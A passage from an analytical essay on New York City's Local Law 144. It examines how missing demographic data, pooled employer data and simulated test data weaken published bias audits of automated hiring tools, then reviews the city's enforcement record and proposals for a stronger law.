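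That is an extreme assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried a milder one, in which the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black:

| Black applicants among the 250 unknown | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 38 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 250 | 0.51 | 1.27 |

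A violation is possible even under the milder assumption. If 38 of the applicants of unknown race were Black, there would be a violation only if the tool selected no more than six of them, or 16 percent, compared with 44 percent of the applicants known to be Black.

Across the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28 percent under the milder one. These percentages measure how many published results depend on people about whom the auditor knows too little, not how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The limits could be even wider if the unknown applicants also changed the comparison group's rate.

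Auditors could easily narrow the range of possible ratios by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 115 of the 250 in the example, at most 135 could be rejected Black applicants. The lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63 if the other groups' rates stayed the same.

DCWP forbids auditors from inferring missing demographic data, for example from names. This prevents errors, since such guesses are often wrong, but it also rules out a method that Meta used to measure ad delivery by race under its settlement.

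### Whose data the auditor uses

The law lets several employers rely on one audit of their pooled data, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute data of its own, but the rule sets no minimum amount. Suppose that a small employer contributes 400 records to a pool of 100,000:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
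| Small employer | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 0.50 |
| Other employers | 24,900 of 49,800 | 23,904 of 49,800 | 0.96 |
| Published result | 25,000 of 50,000 | 23,954 of 50,000 | 0.96 |

The small employer can post a ratio of 0.96 even though it selects women at half the rate of men. Pooling also hid the positions with adverse impact at pymetrics. In the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington's reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical figures, probably because they relied on the same analyses.

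About 16 percent of the reports used "test data", meaning anything other than records of the tool's actual use. The rule allows this when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". DCWP hasn't defined that phrase, and it is unclear what it would mean for an audit, rather than a difference between groups, to be statistically significant. The guidance also suggests test data for employers that don't collect demographic information, so an employer may be able to avoid an audit of its real decisions by never asking applicants about their race.

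DCWP has set no standard for test data either. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the impact ratios will be close to 1 in a large enough sample regardless of how the real tool behaves, so such an audit provides no evidence about the tool. Eightfold's audit used simulated candidates, but they went through the system being audited.

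The rule's measure for scoring tools can also mislead readers when the data are real. It uses the median score as the cut-off, but an employer may interview only the top few percent. In the earlier example, women's scores averaged a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. With equal numbers of men and women, the published ratio would be 0.85, but it would be 0.69 at a cut-off that only 10 percent of men pass.

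For a few tools, a high selection rate is bad for the applicant. HackerRank published audits of software that flags suspected plagiarism, where a group with a low impact ratio is better off because it is flagged less often. A reader who applied the four-fifths rule to the table without knowing this would wrongly conclude that the software disadvantages that group.

Despite these weaknesses, some companies drew broad conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, whose criterion audits end in a pass or fail, passed tools when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool, though few clients would want to publish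 a failed audit.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though these were not proven and one company could account for several. They concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits.

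The state's auditors may still have found only a small part of the problem. DCWP took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither its review nor the state's could reveal an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the department hadn't received a significant number of them. That is weak evidence of compliance. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, staff misrouted 75 percent of the calls and told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP's guidance also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

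Mayuga also said that DCWP lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. This is a fair defence of the slow start, but the city's technology office could have helped review the audits. According to DLA Piper, DCWP did not consult that office on potential violations or use its own enforcement workbook.

DCWP told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

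DCWP has since become more aggressive generally. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. The following month, DCWP (2026) announced compliance notices to more than 270 businesses in a campaign against abusive employment agencies. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described early priorities such as hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but didn't mention audits of hiring tools.

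By the autumn, AI was a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. It also noted that DCWP had more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. These changes address part of Mayuga's complaint about resources, but it is too early to say how they will affect Local Law 144.

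### The case for publishing imperfect ratios

Defenders of the law can argue that published ratios are better than none. In theory, as Wright and colleagues describe it, applicants can avoid employers whose tools treat their group badly, which gives employers and vendors a reason to use fairer tools. The law has also created a market for auditors and a place to try out methods.

Requiring employers to publish their audit reports has some value. Researchers found the random scores, the repeated figures and the missing applicants only because the reports were public, and the state's auditors found 17 potential violations the same way. The reports must also give the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. Anyone can calculate a margin of error from these counts, but not from a criterion audit's signed opinion alone. Because a low ratio carries no automatic penalty,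 employers have less reason to manipulate the figures than they would under a law with a passing score.

The benefit to applicants is less clear. The law doesn't entitle them to an alternative to the automated tool, and many people can't afford to turn down an opening because of the ratios posted on an employer's website. Those ratios can also give false reassurance. When the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, but the law has never required this. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

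On balance, publishing an audit seems worthwhile when the data come from the tool's real use and the report includes the counts. An audit of random numbers is worse than no audit because readers can mistake it for evidence.

### What a better law could change

Legislators could correct many of these faults. They could require an audit whenever a tool scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result. They could require employers to register each audit with the city before using the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues propose, and the city could keep old reports online. They could also require an employer with enough data to publish its own ratios, at its own cut-off, beside the pooled ones. The rules could ban scores that the tool didn't produce. Inspectors could look for violations without waiting for complaints, which the Comptroller's office thinks the current law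 already allows.

A city has less power over vendors, which are often based elsewhere and hold the data and models that auditors need. A state or federal law could place duties on vendors directly.

Other problems would remain under any law. Reporting each employer's results separately would remove the distortion from pooling but leave fewer people in each group. The rule's CV-screening example includes only 17 Native American women, even though it combines several employers and more than 2,500 applicants. A passing score would be hard to apply to 23 ratios, since a fair tool could easily fail one by chance. An annual audit would still describe past applicants, and perhaps an earlier version of the tool.

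Better rules would reduce missing data but probably not eliminate it. Employers can ask applicants their race, but some will decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. In the CV-screening example, if 22 applicants of unknown race, fewer than 1 percent of the total, were all Black and the tool had rejected them, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.8.
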